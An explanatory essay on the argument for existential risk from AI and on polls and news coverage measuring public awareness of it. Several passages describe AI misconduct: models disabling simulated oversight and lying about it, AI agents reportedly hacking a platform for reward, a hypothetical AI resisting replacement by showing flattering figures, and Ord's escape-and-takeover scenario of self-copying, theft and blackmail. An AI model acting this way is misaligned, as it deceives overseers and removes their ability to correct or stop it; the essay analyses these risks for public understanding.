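# Public awareness of existential risk from AI, and how the risk is explained to non-specialists

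## How could useful AI, such as a self-driving car, lead to a global catastrophe?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects, for example by leaving people alive but never again able to decide their own future. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised it, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed. Experts still disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is. Most people know AI from products that help them, such as a translation app or a car that keeps its lane. A self-driving car cannot end civilisation. People who warn of existential risk are worried about a different kind of system,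 which companies build with some of the same methods.

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. Bengio and colleagues give ranking search results and playing chess as examples, and driving a car is another. General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do most intellectual tasks a person can do. Today's chatbots fall somewhere between the two, though a few researchers maintain that general AI already exists. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this can happen because people passively cede control or because AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them.

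In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord set out the argument for general readers in thirteen pages, which an admirer later copied onto a forum under the title *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. Carlsmith's more technical version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), divides the argument into six premises and gives a probability for each. Both versions can be summarised in roughly four steps, and a sceptic can reject any of them.

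### Developers aim at general AI

By the 1980s most AI researchers had given up on general machines and were building specialised ones. Ord credits deep learning with reviving the old ambition of matching people at everything. In deep learning, large neural networks learn from data instead of following a programmer's rules. His main example is AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind built in 2017. It went from novice to grandmaster at chess in four hours, and the same algorithm learned Go from scratch and passed the best human players within eight hours.

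A system that carries out complex plans by itself would be enormously valuable because it could do the work of employees, as Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Governments also have motives to develop advanced AI. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire general AI, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They also describe how progress could speed up as AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which help more with the next generation, and so on past the human level.

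Sceptics deny that developing useful AI will lead to general AI, or that general AI will lead to anything more capable. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) catalogues their objections, including that machine learning is only statistics and that superintelligence is impossible. Others doubt that progress will be fast, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Expert opinion has moved against the sceptics, at least on timing. In a 2016 survey that Ord cites, machine-learning researchers on average gave a 50 percent chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, the corresponding year was 2047. As Ord says of the earlier survey, such figures show what experts find plausible, not when general AI will arrive.

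### A system's goals come out of training

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a deep-learning system acquires its goals through training. Its developers choose data and a signal that rewards some outputs over others, and training adjusts the network until it scores well. "Goal" need not mean anything mental here. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say a system has a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. They also point out that neural networks are effectively black boxes, so nobody can formally verify that one will behave as its makers intend.

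Training can go wrong because the reward is wrong. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, human raters rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. Training can also go wrong when the reward is right. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers taught an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and travelled competently to the old spot. Better planning cures clumsiness, but it can make a system with a wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

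Testing catches some of these errors, but Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. The most advanced systems can also often detect when they are being tested.

An AI system is "misaligned" if its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that some misalignment is likely but argues that it need not be severe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not something to fear. Catastrophe requires a system that gives little weight to whether humanity is disempowered, and he finds no example of training going wrong nearly that badly. Many of the standard examples of training going wrong involve very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect all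 living humans with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sound moral reasons.

That exchange is good evidence that a language model can represent human values, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when it acts over months instead of answering a question. Ord had already granted that a highly intelligent system would work out what people want. In his account, the unsolved problem is how to build one that adopts those values as its own.

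### Almost any goal gives a reason to resist correction

Suppose a capable AI system has a goal that differs from ours. It has reason to resist being switched off, because it would then not reach the goal, and to resist having the goal rewritten, because it would then achieve less of the current one. It also has reason to acquire money, computers and human helpers, which would let it achieve more, and to conceal what it is doing, because people would interfere if they noticed. Ord stresses that this behaviour follows from the goal alone, without fear, resentment or an urge to survive. Philosophers call the general idea instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate aims, above all power, are useful for a very wide range of final aims.

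Thorstad criticizes this step most strongly. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He therefore distinguishes three claims: that power helps with most goals, that AI systems will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument needs the third claim, but he thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that the case for AI resisting shutdown to a catastrophic degree needs substantial extra assumptions and more evidence.

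Tarsney takes a middle position. He models an agent whose final goals are random and finds that, in a precise sense, such an agent will tend to pursue power. But one often cannot rank its options by power without knowing its goals, so the result may predict little about actual behaviour. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the case that worries Ord and Carlsmith.

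Experiments have begun to provide evidence on the dispute. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues review, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The instruction encouraged this, so the tests show less about how models would act without it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 such studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, while the two studies of self-replication had conflicting results.

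Their review covers systems up to mid-2025, and more evidence has appeared since. Rendall and colleagues cite the official reports on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Breaking rules to do well on a task falls far short of seeking power over humanity, but the incident makes it harder to argue that such rule-breaking occurs only in contrived experiments.

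### A system that outmatches people may be impossible to stop

A capable AI system with a wrong goal would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas the damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown is passive. Carlsmith observes that contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

In one scenario Ord sketches, an AI system gains access to the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers. It takes over millions more machines, steals money, and uses blackmail, propaganda or wages to get people to act for it, so it doesn't need robots. Human criminals have already done each of these things. The speculative part, as Ord says, is the final step from something like a rich criminal network to control over the world's future. He suggests this could happen through new weapons, manipulated leaders or rapid self-improvement. Humanity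 might survive, but permanently losing its say over the future would still be an existential catastrophe.

The obvious objection is that people would switch the system off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses a broader version, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which holds that people would have chances to intervene before matters went too far. Bengio and colleagues give the objection some support, since they say that even a capable system with a harmful tendency can do harm only if people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity. Rendall and colleagues answer that people could intervene only before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards it could copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of switching it off. They concede that experts disagree about whether anyone would notice the problem in time.

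Each step depends on the ones before it, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each of Carlsmith's six premises a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of catastrophe at just under 5 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 26 percent. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5 percent, then raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022.

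### What a self-driving car lacks

A self-driving car usually fails the way other machines do. Snow hides the lane markings, or a cyclist does something that was not in the training data, and the software brakes too late. People may die as a result. A car that works well can also do harm, by taking work from taxi drivers. A fault in software shared by thousands of cars could kill many more people. But the operator can halt the fleet, and engineers can study the wreck and correct the software, because the cars do not act to prevent this.

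Of the four steps, the one about training fits a self-driving car fairly well. The car's behaviour also comes out of training, and if its designers reward short journeys too heavily, it may learn to cut in on other drivers. The reasoning about shutdown applies weakly, because a car that someone switches off will not reach its destination. But Carlsmith's argument covers only systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that can represent what they would gain from power over people. A self-driving car plans in a limited way but has neither of the other two properties. It has no model of the engineer who might switch it off and no way to stop her.

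To pose such a threat, a self-driving car's AI would also need generality, long-range goals and wide power to act. Suppose a city handed its whole transport system to a general AI and asked it to cut travel times over the next twenty years. The AI can write software, spend a budget, negotiate with suppliers and email officials. If an official planned to replace it, she would be an obstacle to its goal, and it could try to change her mind, for instance by showing her flattering figures. Thorstad and Ord disagree about whether it would do so. Even then, it would threaten humanity only if it also outmatched people well beyond transport.

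The same field produces both the car and such a system. Ord lists learning to drive among the achievements of deep learning, alongside translation and image-making. He describes researchers and venture capital pouring into AI as a whole while entrepreneurs turn each breakthrough into products such as self-driving cars. Engineers who can train a network to recognise pedestrians have skills that a developer of general AI can use, and a profitable application makes investors more willing to fund the next one. The connection is loose, though, since a firm could sell driver assistance for decades without bringing general AI any closer.

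### Hearing, knowing, worrying and ranking

"Knowing about" this risk can mean several things. A person may have only heard the claim that AI could end humanity, perhaps in a film, or may also know the argument for it well enough to say roughly why anyone believes it. Many people could have heard the claim without knowing the argument. Rendall and colleagues describe a common belief that AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous, and Ord describes a belief that it would need robots, but neither belief is part of the argument.

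Being worried about the risk is different from understanding the argument for it. Thorstad knows the argument in detail and is not persuaded by it, while a headline may alarm someone who has never heard any of its premises. A person can also be sincerely worried about extinction and still give the cost of living a higher priority.

Prompted concern, unprompted awareness and salience each need their own survey question. Prompted concern is the share of people who say they are worried when the question names the risk, and it can include people who first heard of the risk from the pollster. Unprompted awareness is the share who name AI as a possible cause of extinction without being given it as an option, which is a stricter test of whether people remember the idea. Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them. None of the three measures whether people can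 explain how a useful technology might lead to catastrophe.

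## How many people know of the argument?

In December 2022, 7 percent of the Americans in a small online survey named AI when asked an open question about what might cause human extinction. By the end of August 2026, the figure was 34 percent. Both numbers come from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk). The Observatory has tracked public awareness of the risk since it was founded more than five years ago, and its surveys come closest to showing how unprompted awareness has changed over time.

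### What people name without a prompt

In each survey, the Observatory asked participants to "list three events, in order of probability" that they believed "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who listed AI, "robots" or "computers" counted as aware, but "technology" did not count. About 300 adults took part each time, all living in the US and fluent in English. The Observatory recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

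| Survey | Share naming AI | Sampling error (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
| By the end of August 2026 | 34% | ±5 points |

The margins come from the usual formula for a random sample, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. A share of 34 percent among 300 people has a margin of 5.4 points. A change between two surveys has a larger margin because both figures are uncertain. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. The rise from 24 to 34 percent is 10 points, give or take about 7, so the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The rise from 12 to 15 percent is 3 points, give or take 5.5, so there may have been no change at all. The rise over the whole period is 27 points, give or take 6, which is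 far too large to be chance.

The Observatory also claims that awareness is rising faster than before, though it calls this more speculative. Awareness rose by about 1.25 points a month between the last two surveys, compared with 0.45 points a month over the previous twenty months. The difference is 0.8 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. The rise may well have sped up in 2026, but the samples are too small to establish it.

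All these margins of error assume that the participants are a random sample of the public, but people who sign up for paid studies are not. Otto, who reported the December 2025 result for the Observatory, warned that some participants did not take every question seriously and some contradicted themselves. He did not find the 24 percent figure very meaningful by itself, but he concluded that awareness was rising. That seems right, because if the Observatory recruits the same sort of people every time, and a similar number of them answer carelessly, the trend may be roughly correct even if the percentages are wrong.

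### Why naming AI is not the same as knowing the argument

The Observatory's question can miss people who know the argument, and is especially likely to miss those who doubt it, because participants can list only three risks. Someone who knows every step of the argument but gives it a 5 percent chance of being right may still list nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change. The Observatory would count that person as unaware, and might well do the same with a critic such as Thorstad.

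The Observatory's rule can also count people who know nothing of the argument. It counts anyone who writes "robots" after seeing a film about murderous machines, or who writes "AI" and means that a government will let software launch its missiles, which is a different danger from a system that resists correction. Because places on the list are limited, AI can move up when another fear fades, without anybody learning anything new about AI.

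A larger British survey provides a check on the American figure. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities put a nearly identical question to 1,452 adults in Great Britain. It also used Prolific, but it weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, education, region, past vote and other characteristics. It estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI, about the same share as would name natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 percent), pandemics (37 percent) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25 percent).

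The Observatory's figure for Americans a few months earlier was 15 percent. Americans may really have been more aware, but the weighting could explain some of the gap.

Another way to check is to compare answers to open questions with choices from a list. In 2023 the polling company YouGov gave people in Britain a list of possible causes of extinction and let them choose up to three. About 17 percent chose robots or AI, nearly twice the share who named it freely in the Rethink Priorities study a year later. Rethink Priorities speculates that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but worry that naming it will look silly.

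In the US, unlike in Britain, a list produced a lower share than an open question. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16 percent of 1,128 American adult citizens picked robots or AI from a similar list in August 2025. Four months later, 24 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI without a list. Part of the reason is that people choose fewer items from a list. Those who chose anything in the YouGov poll picked about 2.3 causes each, and scaling that up to three would lift AI's share to about 21 percent. But if a list reminds people of AI, as the British figures suggest, the YouGov share should have been clearly higher than the Observatory's. The Observatory's participants probably think about AI more than the average American does, so 34 percent is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate for the whole country.

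The survey evidence is also slightly old, because the last survey came before September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic put warnings of extinction in the news.

### What people say when the question names the risk

The figures are much higher when a pollster brings up extinction first. In April 2023, when 12 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned. The gap is too large to be sampling error. Many people who would not have mentioned the risk themselves said it worried them once they read about it.

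By the autumn of 2026, several pollsters had, within a few weeks of one another, asked Americans about extinction from AI, and their headline figures ranged from 33 to 73 percent. The highest figure, 73 percent, is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. In a poll by the British research firm Public First for Politico, 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a "significant" risk and 26 percent a moderate one, a total of 63 percent, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The lowest and most recent figure is from a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company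 Ipsos, in which 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC's account in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | US adults | What people judged | Strongest answers | With milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 37% "almost certain" or "significant" | 63% at least "moderate" |
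| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | 2,545 | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" | Not reported |

The poll results differ much less if one compares only the strongest answers, which range from 33 to 38 percent. This suggests that a little over a third of American adults take the danger very seriously when a pollster mentions it. The results may be similar partly by chance, since "high risk" is a judgement of probability and "very concerned" describes a feeling.

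People who gave the milder answers may be worried about extinction without thinking it likely. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, while the median was around 15 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent can sensibly be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, because even that chance is serious when everyone's life is at stake, but is unlikely to call it a high risk.

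The other questions in a poll also affect the answers. ABC and its partners asked about extinction alongside other dangers, and 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs and 62 percent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it. Extinction seems less likely when listed with hacking, which has already happened, than it does alone. The poll also differs in using a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. Such a panel usually represents the public better than a panel of volunteers, so this poll deserves somewhat more weight where the polls conflict.

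Even a carefully worded question about extinction doesn't show what people think would cause it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people misusing them. So some of the 73 percent in the Quinnipiac poll are thinking of terrorists or hostile governments, and may not have heard of the idea of a system with the wrong goals that nobody can switch off.

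Two earlier polls show how much results can vary. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, and 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and only 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). It seems unlikely that fear halved in eight months while unprompted awareness was rising, or that registered voters differ so much from other adults. The answer options and the surrounding questions are a more likely cause of the gap.

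The share of people who call AI a top concern depends on the wording of the question too. In The Argument's poll, 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that when Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. A limit of two issues leaves little room for a new subject, and asking about the next five years makes immediate concerns such as current prices less relevant.

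### How concern has changed over time

Polls that repeat the same question are safer to compare. When YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, 46 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, but only 36 percent were in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing news site. YouGov (2025) then recorded 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June. The fall after 2023 is well outside sampling error, while the rise from March to June is near the limit of sampling error.

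The Observatory's figure for people who name AI unprompted doubled from 12 to 24 percent between April 2023 and December 2025. But the share who said they were worried when asked about AI was slightly lower in mid-2025 than in 2023. The most likely explanation is that many of the people who now name AI were already worried, and repeated exposure made the idea easier to recall.

Another YouGov result suggests that people may need little knowledge of the argument to express concern when a pollster asks. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41 percent were concerned, about the same as the 43 percent for AI in June 2025. Two explanations fit these figures. Nearly everyone who worried about a technology may have had AI in mind, or both questions may have picked up a general unease about where technology is heading, which people attach to whatever the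 pollster mentions.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the longest record of how the public feels about AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 37 percent of Americans were more concerned. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that the share was 50 percent by June 2025. A year later, a survey of 3,488 adults found 52 percent more concerned, 37 percent equally both, and 9 percent more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026), down from 18 percent more excited in 2021 (TechSpot, 2026).

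Nearly all of that change had therefore happened by mid-2025, before the latest jump in unprompted awareness. Young adults are an exception. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) shows that the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 40 to 55 percent between 2024 and 2026, while the share among older people stayed level or fell. But someone worried about a first job could give that answer without having thought about extinction.

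### Differences between countries

Outside the US, few pollsters have asked an open question about human extinction. The Observatory's early surveys found that about 11 percent of Dutch participants named AI, compared with 7 percent of Americans, and Rethink Priorities later found 9 percent in Britain. These figures are too close, and the samples too different, to rank the countries, and they don't cover poorer countries.

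The widest international survey measured awareness of AI in general rather than of the argument. In the spring of 2026, Pew asked adults in 36 countries, and separately asked Americans, how much they had heard or read about AI. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) reports that 53 percent had heard or read a lot in Singapore and 4 percent in Bangladesh. Japan had the highest share, at 56 percent, according to Southern's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (2026). The share had risen in 11 of the 25 countries where Pew had asked the same question a year earlier, including by 14 points in Nigeria and 10 in the United Kingdom.

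Income explains much of the difference. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), a median of 50 percent of people across 18 high-income countries had heard a lot about AI, compared with 27 percent across 18 middle-income countries. A median of 28 percent in the middle-income countries had heard nothing about AI, compared with 9 percent in the high-income ones. Those people can hardly have heard that AI might end humanity, except perhaps in a story about robots. So it is still a fair guess that most people in much of the world do not know the argument, though nobody has measured this there.

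Awareness of AI differs as sharply between age groups within countries as it does between richer and poorer countries. In Spain, 67 percent of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 16 percent of those aged 50 and over. In the US, the gap was 19 points.

People may worry less about AI in countries where they know less about it, but the evidence is mixed. The Hindustan Times suggests this explanation for India, which ranked 34th of the 37 countries for having heard a lot about AI and was less apprehensive than middle-income countries as a whole. Pew's medians give it some support, since 40 percent in high-income countries and 31 percent in middle-income countries were more concerned than excited. But Pew notes that general concern follows national income much less closely than expectations of job loss or inequality do. South Korea is a clear exception to the income pattern.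 Only 18 percent there were more concerned than excited, according to Southern, although Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that about seven in ten expected AI to lead to job loss.

The polling company Gallup also surveyed 37 countries, but it asked a different question and got more positive answers. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that people in Western countries express high levels of worry. The Gallup and Pew results don't necessarily conflict, because the largest group in many countries told Pew that they felt concern and excitement equally. Neither survey's headline result is about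 extinction.

A Russian poll asked a question closer to the argument. On 3–6 November 2026 the pollster Russian Field and the popular-science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), a Russian newspaper, reports that 18 percent called them definitely justified and 41 percent rather justified. The newspaper gives the total as more than 60 percent, but the two figures add up to 59. Another 31 percent thought the fears exaggerated, and 10 percent could not say.

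The closest American figure comes from the Yahoo News poll of October 2025, in which 63 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. Russians and Americans look similar, although the polls were a year apart and the Russian pollsters mentioned the fears before asking about them. Both questions were about loss of control, which people can expect without expecting extinction.

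In Russia, older people were more likely to think the fears justified, with 68 percent of those over 60 agreeing, against 49 percent of those aged 18 to 29. The pattern was reversed when YouGov gave Americans a list of possible causes of extinction in August 2025, and 21 percent of the youngest adults picked AI, against 11 percent of the oldest. Some of that contrast may come from the questions, since agreeing that a fear is justified takes less conviction than choosing AI over an asteroid.

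### Who has heard the argument, and who could explain it

None of these polls reports how many people have heard the argument for existential risk from AI. The nearest result comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69 percent had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and greater oversight. Much of the coverage that month mentioned extinction, so it is no longer safe to say that most Americans have never come across the claim. But people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and someone could follow this story while believing the companies were worried about hackers rather than extinction.

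People's ratings of their own knowledge do not show how many know of the argument either. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 55 percent said they understood the issues surrounding AI a great deal or a fair amount. To find out whether those people knew of the argument, pollsters would have to ask what they thought the issues were.

A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey on a different subject shows a better way to measure awareness. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 about "hallucination", the tendency of chatbots to make things up. It measured separately whether people had heard of hallucination, whether they said they understood it, and whether they had the facts right. About 47 percent agreed that they had heard people say AI can hallucinate, and about 40 percent said they knew what people meant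 by it. A larger share, 68 percent, correctly rejected the statement that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up.

Many people may well have heard the claim that AI might kill everyone without knowing the argument for it, because the claim is short and makes a good headline, while the reasons take several steps to explain. A pollster could test this by asking people whether they have heard the claim, then asking them to explain in their own words why anyone believes it, and counting how many mention a system pursuing a goal that its makers did not intend.

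## Why had so few people met the argument before 2023?

The argument that AI could end humanity had been in print for more than half a century by December 2022, yet only 7 percent of the Observatory's American participants named AI. Some of the others may have known the argument and rejected it, but until about 2014 most people had little chance to encounter it except in films. After that, they heard the claim far more often than the reasons for it.

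### Who read the argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) gave an early version of the idea that AI could improve itself far past the human level. He wrote that once people had built one machine cleverer than any person, they would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Few people outside his profession could have come across this. Most writers date the paper to 1965. It grew out of talks at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in 1963, according to Good's own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. It appeared in a book series for computing specialists. Even they did not get a plain warning, since Good opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. He reached more people in 1965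 through the magazine New Scientist, where he argued that a machine could match or exceed human intelligence, according to the AI chip maker Graphcore (2016). That claim is one premise of the argument and gives no reason for alarm by itself.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium, and the *Whole Earth Review*, a small countercultural magazine, printed a version. His audience probably consisted of engineers and science-fiction fans.

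In the 2000s the argument moved to the internet and a handful of institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Anyone could follow the argument in detail on LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009, but only by working through long essays on reasoning and probability. Discussions of AI and the "singularity" rarely leave out Good's reasoning, according to the technology site Gizmodo, but few people were having such discussions.

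The audience grew sharply in 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a dense book from an academic publisher, reached a New York Times list of best-selling science books. Far more people saw headlines about the risk than read the book. Elon Musk, who recommended it, called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could mean the end of the human race.

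Headlines reported the claim without much of the reasoning behind it. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) quotes a 2015 New York Times article about why people like Musk and Hawking were worried. The first reason in the article is that machines are starting to make decisions although they have no morality, which is quite different from the argument about goals and resistance to correction. Both men also signed an open letter in January 2015, as did thousands of others, including many AI researchers. The letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and it did not mention extinction.

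A British Science Association poll from the same year, cited by Fast and Horvitz, found that one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. Yet nine years later, only 9 percent of British adults named AI unprompted in the Rethink Priorities study. Either the warnings of 2014 and 2015 had faded from memory, or many people had agreed with the pollster's statement without thinking of extinction.

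### Newspapers wrote mostly about products and business

An ordinary reader was most likely to meet the argument in the news, and several research teams have measured how newspapers covered AI. Fast and Horvitz searched every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated its optimism and marked the hopes and fears it expressed. They marked loss of control only 231 times in those thirty years, or about eight times a year. The true count is probably lower, because Fast and Horvitz included a paragraph if even one worker marked it. When they checked this rule for military uses of AI, another of the fears, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it.

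The share of articles on AI that raised the fear of losing control of it more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, and Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. But optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The topics associated with AI were mostly things it could do, such as chess in the late 1990s, search engines in the 2000s and driverless vehicles after 2010, although "doomsday" also appeared after 2010.

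*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed 399 articles published in five large newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. The main topic was business in 35 percent of the articles, science and technology in 24 percent, and a threat from AI in about 9 percent (34 articles), a category not limited to extinction. Journalists were fairly specific about job losses, privacy and misuse, but vague about threats to human existence. That vagueness may have kept readers from the argument as much as the small number of articles did.

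In Britain, much of the coverage came from the industry itself. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) summarises an analysis of eight months of reporting in six news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, including smartphones and running shoes. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Twelve percent mentioned Musk. Some of those articles probably repeated his warnings, but he also runs car and rocket companies, so a mention of him is weak evidence that an article discussed extinction.

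Studies of other countries and longer periods had similar results. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies in Germany, reaches a similar conclusion, drawing on work that includes an analysis of more than 16,000 German articles and blog posts from 2005 to 2020. Opgenhaffen found more optimism than pessimism about AI and automation in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1985 and 2020. These results are not fully independent, since the summaries cover some of the same studies and the New York Times appears repeatedly.

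Other researchers have found less enthusiasm. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023, in which reporting was more critical than people had assumed. *Media's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports a balanced picture in 166 American articles from 2014 to 2023. Both periods run past the release of ChatGPT. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three American dailies took a cautious tone and emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. A newspaper could regularly criticise AI, for example over biased hiring software, without its readers learning that anyone feared it could cause human extinction.

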